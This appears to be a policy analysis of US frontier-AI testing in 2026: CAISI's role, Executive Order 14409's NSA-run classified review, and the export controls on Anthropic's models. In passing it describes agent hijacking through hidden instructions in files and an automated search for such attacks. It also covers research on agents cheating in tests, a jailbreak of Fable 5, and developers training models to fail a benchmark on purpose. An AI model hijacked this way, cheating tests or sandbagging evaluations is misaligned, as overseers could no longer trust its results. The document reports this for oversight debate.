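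The centre then runs automated tests of general abilities, such as software engineering and mathematics, and specialised tests in cyber, chemistry and biology. In cyber, its testers examine whether a model can find vulnerabilities, write code that exploits them and automate the routine parts of an attack. In biology, they look at tasks such as predicting and designing biological molecules. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the TRAINS members regularly give feedback.

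NIST said that the May agreements support testing in a classified setting, which some questions require, but did not say whether any had taken place. Such testing fits Lutnick's remit if another agency leads the classified part and the centre supplies the model and the engineers, but the centre then depends on that agency's willingness to share.

Finally, the results go back to the developer, which decides how to respond. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements". Findings also go to other parts of the government. The March presentation says one goal of TRAINS is to distribute them to national security partners "for use in their mission space". CISA's mission is defence. The NSA both defends networks and spies on foreign ones, so a report that a model is good at breaking into computers could interest it for either purpose.

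Outside specialists have questioned how much such testing can establish. Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a security non-profit, told Goldman that his organisation had identified 23 risks inside the "black box" of frontier models, which only the vendors manage at present. He wanted regulators to open the box to scrutiny. Testers can learn more from a model without safeguards than from the public product, but they do not necessarily learn how the company trained it or what data it used. Rob van der Veer, of the consultancy Software Improvement Group, argued that models will remain fragile however much anyone tests them, so organisations should design their systems on the assumption that the model can fail. Neither objection is a reason to stop testing, but both count against treating a completed evaluation as a certificate of safety.

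### What the public could see

By 5 May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST gave the total without listing the models or the results. The total therefore shows that developers were cooperating, but not whether any of them changed a model or delayed a release because of the findings.

The centre was much more open about its methods. In January 2025, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, it published experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or file that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. Its engineers built an imitation of Google's office software, used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files, and released their improved test code.

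They later built a system that uses evolutionary search to find such attacks automatically. It keeps the attacks that come closest to success, varies them and tries again, and measures how much effort a successful attack takes. NIST argued that this gives a more accurate picture than a fixed list of known attacks, because real attackers adapt to the defences they meet. The centre also published research on how AI agents try to cheat in tests, and draft guidelines for people who run automated evaluations.

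Of its results for named models, the centre most publicised those for Chinese systems. It released evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026, and Budd praised this research for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. The emphasis may have an innocent explanation, since DeepSeek's models are open-weight and the centre therefore needs no agreement with the company and owes it no confidentiality. The Action Plan had also asked for publications on Chinese models. Still, Americans could learn more from the centre about the flaws of Chinese models than about those of the American models they used.

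Developers sometimes publish outside testers' findings in the "system cards" that accompany new models. Transformer found that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable credited several vulnerabilities to UK AISI and none to CAISI. It took this as a sign that the British testers were better. That may be right, but if CAISI passed on its findings in confidence, their absence from a public document is weak evidence that it found nothing. Outsiders had no good way to tell, and they had even less evidence after June 2026, when the administration reportedly stopped the centre from publishing its assessments.

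### Four days in April

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, became the centre's director and was out of the post four days later. According to Tom's Hardware, he had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take the job.

In the Commerce Department's account, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Burns was still in the "onboarding process" when the department chose somebody else. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

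Press accounts attribute the decision to the White House. According to MeriTalk and Tom's Hardware, the Washington Post reported that Burns had to resign and that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had declared it a "supply chain risk". According to Goldman, unnamed officials gave reporters another reason, which was that nobody had told them about the appointment.

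Both reasons may be true. An official who learns late of an appointment has a grievance about procedure, and the appointee's link to an unpopular company makes it worse. But the evidence about motive comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may have wanted to justify their own role, and the only explanation the department gave on the record was that it preferred the other candidate. It is better established that the department, which housed the centre, had picked the director and that he was gone within days, with no hearing or vote required. His post had no legal protection because no statute had created the centre. Members of both parties had introduced bills to give it a statutory basis, but Congress had not passed one.

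The department next chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office. His connections could have helped the centre work with the agencies it needed, but he resigned in July, three months after his appointment, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### The announcement that disappeared

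Fall had been in the post for less than two weeks when the centre announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In the announcement, he said the agreements would help the centre expand its work "at a critical moment". Six days later, on 11 May, the page showed an error message. The link then redirected to the centre's general website, as Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported.

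The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, and the three companies did not comment. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* suggested that readers would take the deletion as evidence of disagreement inside the government. The timing is consistent with such disagreement, because the White House was considering an executive order on reviewing models before release, and some officials may not have wanted the centre to present its own voluntary scheme as the government's policy. But this is a guess, and a dispute over the wording would have led to the same error message.

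The deletion did not cancel the agreements. The centre continued to operate and test frontier models, according to two sources who spoke to Transformer that summer. NIST's e-mail bulletin had already carried the opening paragraphs to subscribers, so the text did not vanish entirely. But the centre could no longer point to an official page that told companies and other agencies what its testers were entitled to do.

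In August Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick for the "specific justifications" for removing Burns and deleting the page. Khanna gave the department until 1 September to reply.

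## Executive Order 14409: the National Security Agency decides which models need review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, three weeks after CAISI's announcement of its new testing agreements disappeared. The order does not mention CAISI. Much of it covers ordinary cyber defence, such as protecting federal networks and hiring specialists, but Section 3 creates a new way for the government to examine AI models before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the most important decision in that process, which is which models need review.

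### Who designs, who advises and who decides

Section 3 gave three departments sixty days, until 1 August, to build a classified benchmark and design a voluntary framework for reviewing models. The departments were the Treasury, Defense (acting through the NSA director) and Homeland Security (acting through the head of CISA). They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross), the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the commerce secretary (through the director of NIST).

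Published summaries don't clearly separate the agencies that design the benchmark and the framework from those that only advise. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) listed NIST with the agencies that had to act. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) left the Treasury out of its list for the benchmark and put NIST among the bodies developing the framework, although it described NIST's role correctly further on. Under the signed order, the Commerce Department can comment on both designs, but the other three departments are free to ignore its comments.

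The benchmark tests models for "advanced cyber capabilities", such as finding or exploiting software flaws on a large scale. The agencies use it to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order gives no further public definition. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

The order then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. The phrase could mean the choice of threshold or the decision on a particular model. Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) took it to mean the decision on a model, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) took it to cover both. Either way, the director must consult Cairncross, Kratsios, the head of CISA and other defence officials as appropriate, but need not consult NIST.

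Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model, so a developer can ignore the whole process without violating the order.

### One model's path through the review

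Suppose a developer has built a closed model called Heron and plans to release it to a few banks and hospitals on 31 March and to the public on 1 May.

1. In the winter the developer asks the government whether Heron is likely to be a covered frontier model.
2. Government testers run the classified benchmark. The order does not name the agency that does this, so it could be the NSA, CAISI or several bodies together.
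3. The NSA director consults the other officials and decides. If Heron is below the threshold, the developer carries on as planned. Suppose that it is above.
4. From 1 March the government may examine Heron for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order's examples of organisations that might need such help include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.
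6. On 31 March the partners receive Heron and use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. A clearinghouse led by the Treasury coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.
7. On 1 May the developer releases Heron to everyone.

The 30 days count back from the release to partners, so in this example the government gets the model two months before the public does. That lead would be shorter if the two releases were closer together.

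If the reviewers decide on day 29 that Heron is dangerous, they can ask the developer to delay, repair or restrict it, but the order gives them no power to withhold Heron from release. The administration may try other powers, as it did with Anthropic's models later in June.

### The draft that Trump would not sign

Trump had planned to sign the order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

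Politico had published the draft on 22 May, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found two notable differences, both in section 3. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a covered model, which some in industry wanted to cut to 14, and the signed order allows 30. The signed order also added the commerce secretary to the people the designers must consult.

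EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry objected to a 90-day review because it would slow product releases. But the shorter review gives testers only a third of the time to learn how to get the most out of an unfamiliar model. The Congressional Research Service listed as a possible gap in the scheme that the review may be too short to identify the risks.

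The addition of Commerce may reflect the other dispute, over which officials should control testing. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, described the order as a win for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in evaluations. According to the newspaper's sources, other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

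OpenAI sided with CAISI. It discussed the centre's importance with officials and publicly called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI had an interest in this outcome, because it had worked with the centre for years and a civilian body that cannot block a release is an easier partner than an intelligence agency. But it also had direct experience of the testing, which its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called sophisticated. A third camp worried more about the burden of testing than about who ran it. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that an overzealous process under any agency could slow deployment.

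### The memorandum of 5 June

Three days after the order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers the use of AI by the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. Its main purpose is to get advanced models into use in these organisations quickly. It also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden directive that the TRAINS Taskforce was created to carry out.

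Two of its tasks overlap with CAISI's work. First, the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA, through its AI Security Center, were to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, by 3 October, to protect the companies' technology from theft. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises, shared threat intelligence and help with vetting staff. Second, the NSA and the director of national intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security by the same date. Kratsios and Cairncross would review the methods before publication, "where appropriate".

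The Journal pointed out that a section on AI threats named security officials and left out CAISI. No part of the memorandum mentions CAISI, NIST or the Commerce Department, and the commerce secretary is not among the fifteen officials Trump addressed it to. The memorandum's focus on national security doesn't seem to explain these omissions. Like Commerce, the Office of Personnel Management is not mainly a national security agency, yet its director is on the list, and less than a year earlier the AI Action Plan had asked CAISI to build tests related to national security.

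The memorandum also gives the NSA an interest in using the models it judges. As part of the intelligence community, the agency must help to adopt the best models "without delay", while under the executive order its director decides which ones are capable enough to need a review. An agency can do both jobs honestly, and using the models every day may well help it understand them better. An outsider would still want to check that a model's usefulness to the NSA had not affected the agency's judgment of how dangerous the model is.

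### The instruction to stop publishing

The Journal's anonymous sources said that by the week after the order, administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect. In the reply that the newspaper printed, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston did not contradict this account. She said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

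The announcement disappeared in May because White House officials told CAISI to remove it while they completed the order, according to the same report, which again cites people familiar with the matter. If so, the deletion and the halt were part of the same effort to keep CAISI quiet until the new arrangement was ready.

After the instruction, CAISI continued to test models internally and work with other agencies, and NIST continued some of its public work on AI evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in late July the agency launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that uses its own unpublished data to grade models in selected areas.

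The first well-documented objection from Congress came from Budd, a Republican. On 30 June he asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", which left room for secrecy where needed. He argued that good public research helps American companies that build models and benchmarks.

In August, a group of Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the administration to explain its "current policy and approach to limiting access to advanced AI models", according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). A release from Senator Warner's office (2026) said they feared that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models would make Chinese ones look cheaper and more predictable. On 5 August, Republican Senator Jim Banks wrote to Bessent about the lack of federal oversight of models that companies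 have built but not released. His office's *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026) cited the Hugging Face break-in, which no one traced to an OpenAI model for several days.

Khanna's letter to the commerce secretary on 13 August was narrower. He asked about CAISI's leadership and why the center had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Secrecy is hard to justify here, because the Action Plan had specifically called for that research, and publishing a finding that a chatbot repeats the Chinese Communist Party's account of history does not help anyone attack a computer network.

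### What has taken effect

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would learn the details.

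The administration decided not to publish the framework. Most public information about it comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) and Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). By their account, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Several officials from different parts of the administration, rather than one agency, review covered models.

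This description may be broader than the executive order's test, which is a score for cyber capabilities alone, because "national security risks" could also include help with biological weapons. The reported framework is narrower in another way, because it exempts open-weight models and the order does not. One practical reason might be that nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it, but that is also a reason to review it before release. The exemption leaves the Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington out of review. Some American developers of open models are also unhappy with it, because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

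Companies would reportedly submit models that were almost ready for release. Testers would see something close to the final product, but developers would have less time to fix any problems the testers found. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company would have to limit its own employees' access. These limits could help prevent damage from unreleased models in use inside a company, which the Hugging Face incident showed can happen. They would also make taking part more of a burden, because a company might lose the use of its best model for a month.

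The benchmark was due on the same day as the framework, but its status is harder to establish. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported on 12 August that the administration had not explained when testing would begin. Two weeks later, the NSA's deputy director described the agency's role in the voluntary programme but did not say which companies were in it. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that the agency wanted access to every model. This sounds broader than the order, which provides for access to covered models, although testers have to examine a model before they can tell whether it is covered.

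The clearest confirmation that the review is in use comes from OpenAI. In early September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the companies nor the administration had to release results or say who had taken part. Attendance at the August meeting is therefore weak evidence that a company submits its models.

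OpenAI and Anthropic were also asked to keep new models from UK AISI until American testers had finished, reportedly by the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The official said the purpose was to secure American systems first. If the companies comply, UK AISI has to wait for a review whose rules it may not have seen.

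CAISI's role remains uncertain. On the day of the August meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, and CAISI was the main civilian body that ran them. Altman, speaking about the Astra review, stressed the importance of working with "the safety institutes in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere". These remarks suggest that CAISI's engineers do much of the testing, but they don't show that the engineers have any say in the verdict, and the order does not give them one.

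### The argument over classified tests

One argument for leaving the benchmark with security agencies is that its contents are sensitive. A good cyber test draws on real attack methods, so an adversary who read it could work out which methods the American government knows about and can detect, and then choose others. Hickok, otherwise a severe critic of the order, accepts this point.

The NSA can also compare a model with what hostile states can already do. If civilian testers find that a model breaks into a practice network in six hours, they cannot tell whether it would help a foreign intelligence service without knowing whether that service already has people or tools that can do it in two. Either a few cleared testers are given that intelligence, or the test is run without it.

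A secret threshold is also harder to game. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to fail them without losing the underlying skill, or stop short of the score that triggers a review. The Congressional Research Service recognises that early review gives the government time to look for vulnerabilities and ways to abuse the model before many people have it. It also warns that a federal store of sensitive details about the newest models would be an attractive target for spies and criminals.

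Hickok mainly objects that outsiders cannot find out whether the system works. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. She expects freedom-of-information requests to fail too. Even a developer's own engineers might not learn how their model scored if they lack security clearances. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes criteria and courts or independent experts can later examine the records.

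This matters even if everyone at the NSA is competent and honest. If the threshold is too high, dangerous models would be released without review, and the agency would see no failures in its records because it never examined those models as covered ones. If the threshold is too low, companies face needless delays but cannot show that other models with the same score avoided them. The Federation of American Scientists makes the related criticism that one official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake.

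Critics who disagree about regulation both object to the framework's secrecy. Nolan quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable rules, as saying that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only technology companies can read it. She also quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who thinks the administration is building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Section 3 expressly bars a licence, but Thierer is worried about what happens in practice. A company that needs government contracts, or fears an export restriction, may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. The strength of this argument depends on how the administration treats companies that refuse, and no refusal under the framework has yet become public.

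A benchmark limited to cyber skills could miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at biology. The model would stay below the threshold, and under the order no one would ask to examine it for 30 days. The danger is plausible, since Anthropic reported in September that it had shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. Hickok adds that the order does not address privacy or civil liberties, although the NSA would get early access to systems trained on large amounts of personal data. Defenders can answer that CAISI still tests for chemical and biological risks under its own agreements. That is a fair answer about testing, but the public has not been able to see the results since June.

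Security officials have a good case for keeping the test questions secret. They have a much weaker case for keeping the framework secret, which covers matters like who may submit a model and how officials protect it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, a White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which is true but isn't a security reason.

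### Proposals for outside checks

The smallest change would be to add the unclassified summary that Hickok says is missing. It could give Congress the number of models reviewed, the kinds of risk tested, the number of models that crossed the threshold and whether any developer changed its plans, without revealing test questions. UK AISI went further when it published its results for Mythos. Naming each covered model might show thieves which one to steal, so a public version could give only totals, with the names reserved for cleared members of Congress.

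The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, as second assessors of the evaluation standards. These centres have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they do not take money from the companies whose models they would examine. The agencies would keep the final decision. The Federation acknowledges that the extra step takes time and money, and a 30-day review leaves little time. The centres also depend on contracts with the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

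The same proposal would have NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. This would be useful whatever happens to the benchmark, because early access to a powerful model is a commercial advantage as well as a defensive one. Currently, a bank that does not get early access cannot find out why a competitor did.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, co-sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would go further and put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. She argues that oversight belongs where it "can be seen and questioned, not buried inside the national security apparatus". A civilian agency would still need the NSA's intelligence to judge the most serious cyber risks, so such a law would also have to specify what the NSA must share.

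## The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models: who decided and on what evidence

The review framework in Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a 2018 export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched them off worldwide. CAISI, which is part of the same department, had reportedly tested the technology days earlier. It is hard to establish how much CAISI's work influenced the decision, because most of the evidence comes from private letters and unnamed officials.

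### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general users and had safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 went to a limited group with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had approved the release.

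Three days later the government reversed its position. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon had found a jailbreak in Fable 5 and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had passed the information to officials. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign nationals could use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

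The rest of the episode took place mostly in private meetings:

- On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick and Sean Cairncross to lift the restrictions.
- On 15 June senior Anthropic engineers met officials at the Commerce Department. The two sides had been in contact virtually every day since the letter, Reuters reported.
- On 23 June Legion, a legal AI start-up, sued the government because its developers in Canada had lost access, according to SC Magazine UK.
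- On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. His letter did not mention Fable 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) noted.
- On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic began to restore access the next day.

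### Why Anthropic had to obey

The legal power belongs to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Exporters normally learn from the published rules whether they need a licence. BIS can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells it that it now needs a licence where the published rules did not require one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has often used these letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular customers in China. BIS had never before sent one that covered every foreigner in the world.

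Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The other applies when a product might reach a foreign military intelligence service, and Lutnick wrote that officials feared this would happen in China, Russia or other countries of concern. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

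A developer can legally decline a review under the executive order, but it breaks the law if it exports without a required licence. The order does not authorise a mandatory licence, but this limits only what officials can do under the order and does not change export law. The Commerce Department therefore held the strongest power over a release, even though it has only an advisory role in the voluntary framework.

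It is much less clear that the export law reaches a chatbot. Suppose a Canadian engineer in Seattle asks Fable 5 to check some code. She receives a few paragraphs of text, and the model stays on its server. Commerce can try to call this a "deemed export", because the rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to her home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether she has received any technology. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

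The government's best answer may be distillation, in which a foreign laboratory collects a huge number of a model's answers and trains its own model on them. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay counters that engineers can sometimes work backwards from ordinary finished software to its source code, yet the rules on deemed exports exempt the finished software. If that laborious process does not count as a release, it is hard to see why distillation should. Legion made a similar argument in court a week before Lutnick withdrew the requirement.

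The procedure had few checks inside the government either. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the controls had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, including those to supply a single foreign customer, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter, even one that imposes a worldwide restriction.

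### The officials and what they wanted

Lutnick signed the letters, but Transformer describes the decision as the result of a "war of influence" among people close to the president, including David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and several business leaders. In its account, Lutnick seems to have had less influence than some of them. The table combines this account, which draws partly on Politico's reporting, with on-the-record statements by Lutnick and Kessler.

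| Official | Post | Reported part and position |
|---|---|---|
| Howard Lutnick | Commerce secretary | Signed all three letters; cited the risk from foreign military intelligence |
| Jeffrey Kessler | Head of BIS | Joined the discussions; later defended the controls in Congress |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic and reopen access |
| Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff | Pressed for the same outcome as Bessent |
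| Ryan Baasch | Deputy director, National Economic Council | Pushed for demands that were easier on industry, closer to Sacks's view |
| Sean Cairncross | National Cyber Director | Joined the discussions; position not reported |
| Will Scharf, Richard Walters and Walker Barrett | White House staff | Joined the discussions; positions not reported |
| Chris Fall | Director of CAISI | Received a briefing on the model's capabilities; held technical meetings after the shutdown |

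Earlier in June, Bessent had reportedly wanted security to count for more in model evaluations, but now he was pressing to get a restricted model back into use, so his position does not fit a simple contest between security and industry. Nobody from the NSA is on the list, although the executive order had just made its director responsible for deciding which models need review.

Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already declared a supply chain risk. Semafor reported that American officials thought Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern would explain a restriction on foreigners better than the jailbreak does, because Americans can misuse a jailbreak too.

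### How much CAISI's findings counted

Anthropic said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

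The company had an interest in calling the problem small, but it was right to compare its model with others, because a bypass matters most if it gives an attacker something he could not get elsewhere. One demonstration cannot settle whether this one does, since a method that exposes minor flaws in one codebase might expose serious flaws in another. Testers could try the same method on Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, move on to harder targets and compare the results. CAISI had the staff and access to do this. If it did, it has not published the results, and in June the White House reportedly told it to stop publishing.

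The documents show little about CAISI's role. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Lutnick's first letter cited a risk from military intelligence services but did not explain how they would use the models. Anthropic also complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

Kessler's testimony is the best evidence on the record. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about reports of Jassy's warning, Kessler replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". She asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, and he said assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. So CAISI normally does this work, but Kessler did not say that it had examined this jailbreak or recommended the controls.

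The claim that CAISI had little influence comes from Transformer, which relied partly on anonymous sources. It wrote only that the centre "seems to have tested" the model and that the evaluations "seem to have had little influence" on what happened. The timing gives the claim some support, because Fall's known meetings took place on the Monday after the shutdown, when he could affect only how the restrictions ended.

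The sudden reversal does not show that officials overruled their testers. Even thousands of hours of testing will miss some jailbreaks, and Anthropic said that perfect resistance to them was probably impossible at present. If Amazon's method was new to CAISI, Lutnick could not have learned from the earlier tests how dangerous it was.

CAISI may have had more influence on the decision to restore access. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" on the risks, after two weeks of daily talks that included technical staff. But Bessent and Wiles wanted access restored anyway, so Lutnick might have sent the same letter whatever CAISI found.

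### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

On the day Anthropic got partial permission for Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. SC Magazine UK reported that the White House had asked for the limit because of the model's advanced capabilities. The administration later approved a wider release. Transformer judged that CAISI was only peripherally involved in this case too.

OpenAI accepted the limit before launch, so it did not have to withdraw a product that customers already used. There is no report of an is-informed letter to OpenAI, but its executives had just watched Anthropic lose its two best models in an evening, so it is hard to know how free they felt to refuse. In July, Kessler told Congress that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that companies tempted to skip the voluntary review were now aware of this, according to S&P Global.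 In their letter of 3 August, Kirsten Gillibrand and four other senators asked what legal authority officials rely on when they demand changes to a model and raise the prospect of export controls (U.S. Senate, 2026).

The GPT-5.6 case also weakens the theory that the June controls were only about Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Within two weeks of imposing them, the administration limited the best new model of a competitor that had no such quarrel. It treated Anthropic more harshly, but it was worried about more than one company.

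### The effect on foreign testers

A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI had access to both models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The minister was describing past tests, so the statement does not show whether British testers could still use the models that week.

UK AISI probably had no access to the restricted models from 12 June until at least 1 July. The export rules count an organisation incorporated abroad as a foreign person, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that the ban applied to cyber defenders from partner countries. Anthropic had in any case disabled the models for everyone. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reported that Downing Street was lobbying the White House for a British exemption by 15 June,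 but the organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June were all American. There is no sign that the two governments made a private arrangement. UK AISI had finished its pre-release tests before it lost access, but it could not check the disputed jailbreak itself while the US government was deciding how to respond.

Other foreign governments had less to lose because few had comparable access. The European Union was still trying to obtain Mythos to study it, according to The Jerusalem Post. Organisations in more than 15 countries, including hospitals, power companies and water suppliers, had used Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

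British access was still not secure after the controls ended. In September, the White House reportedly asked for new models to be kept from UK AISI, without imposing a licence requirement. It dropped the request in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report relayed by LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

### Political judgment and technical evidence

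There is a good argument for leaving such decisions to political officials. CAISI can measure how often a jailbreak works and what it lets an attacker do, but those measurements cannot determine how great a risk of Chinese military use would justify withdrawing a product from, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people. That judgment involves intelligence, alliances and economic cost, and a commerce secretary answers to the president and Congress for getting it wrong. Lutnick's side could add that he had technical advice available and removed the controls in less than three weeks.

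But nothing required him to ask for the advice, show Anthropic the evidence or explain his decision. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. The partial return of access had the same weakness. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression said of the list of approved companies that "no one knows how these companies are picked", according to a report carried by Hiru News. Even Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, if a statute sets out a fair process "grounded in technical facts".

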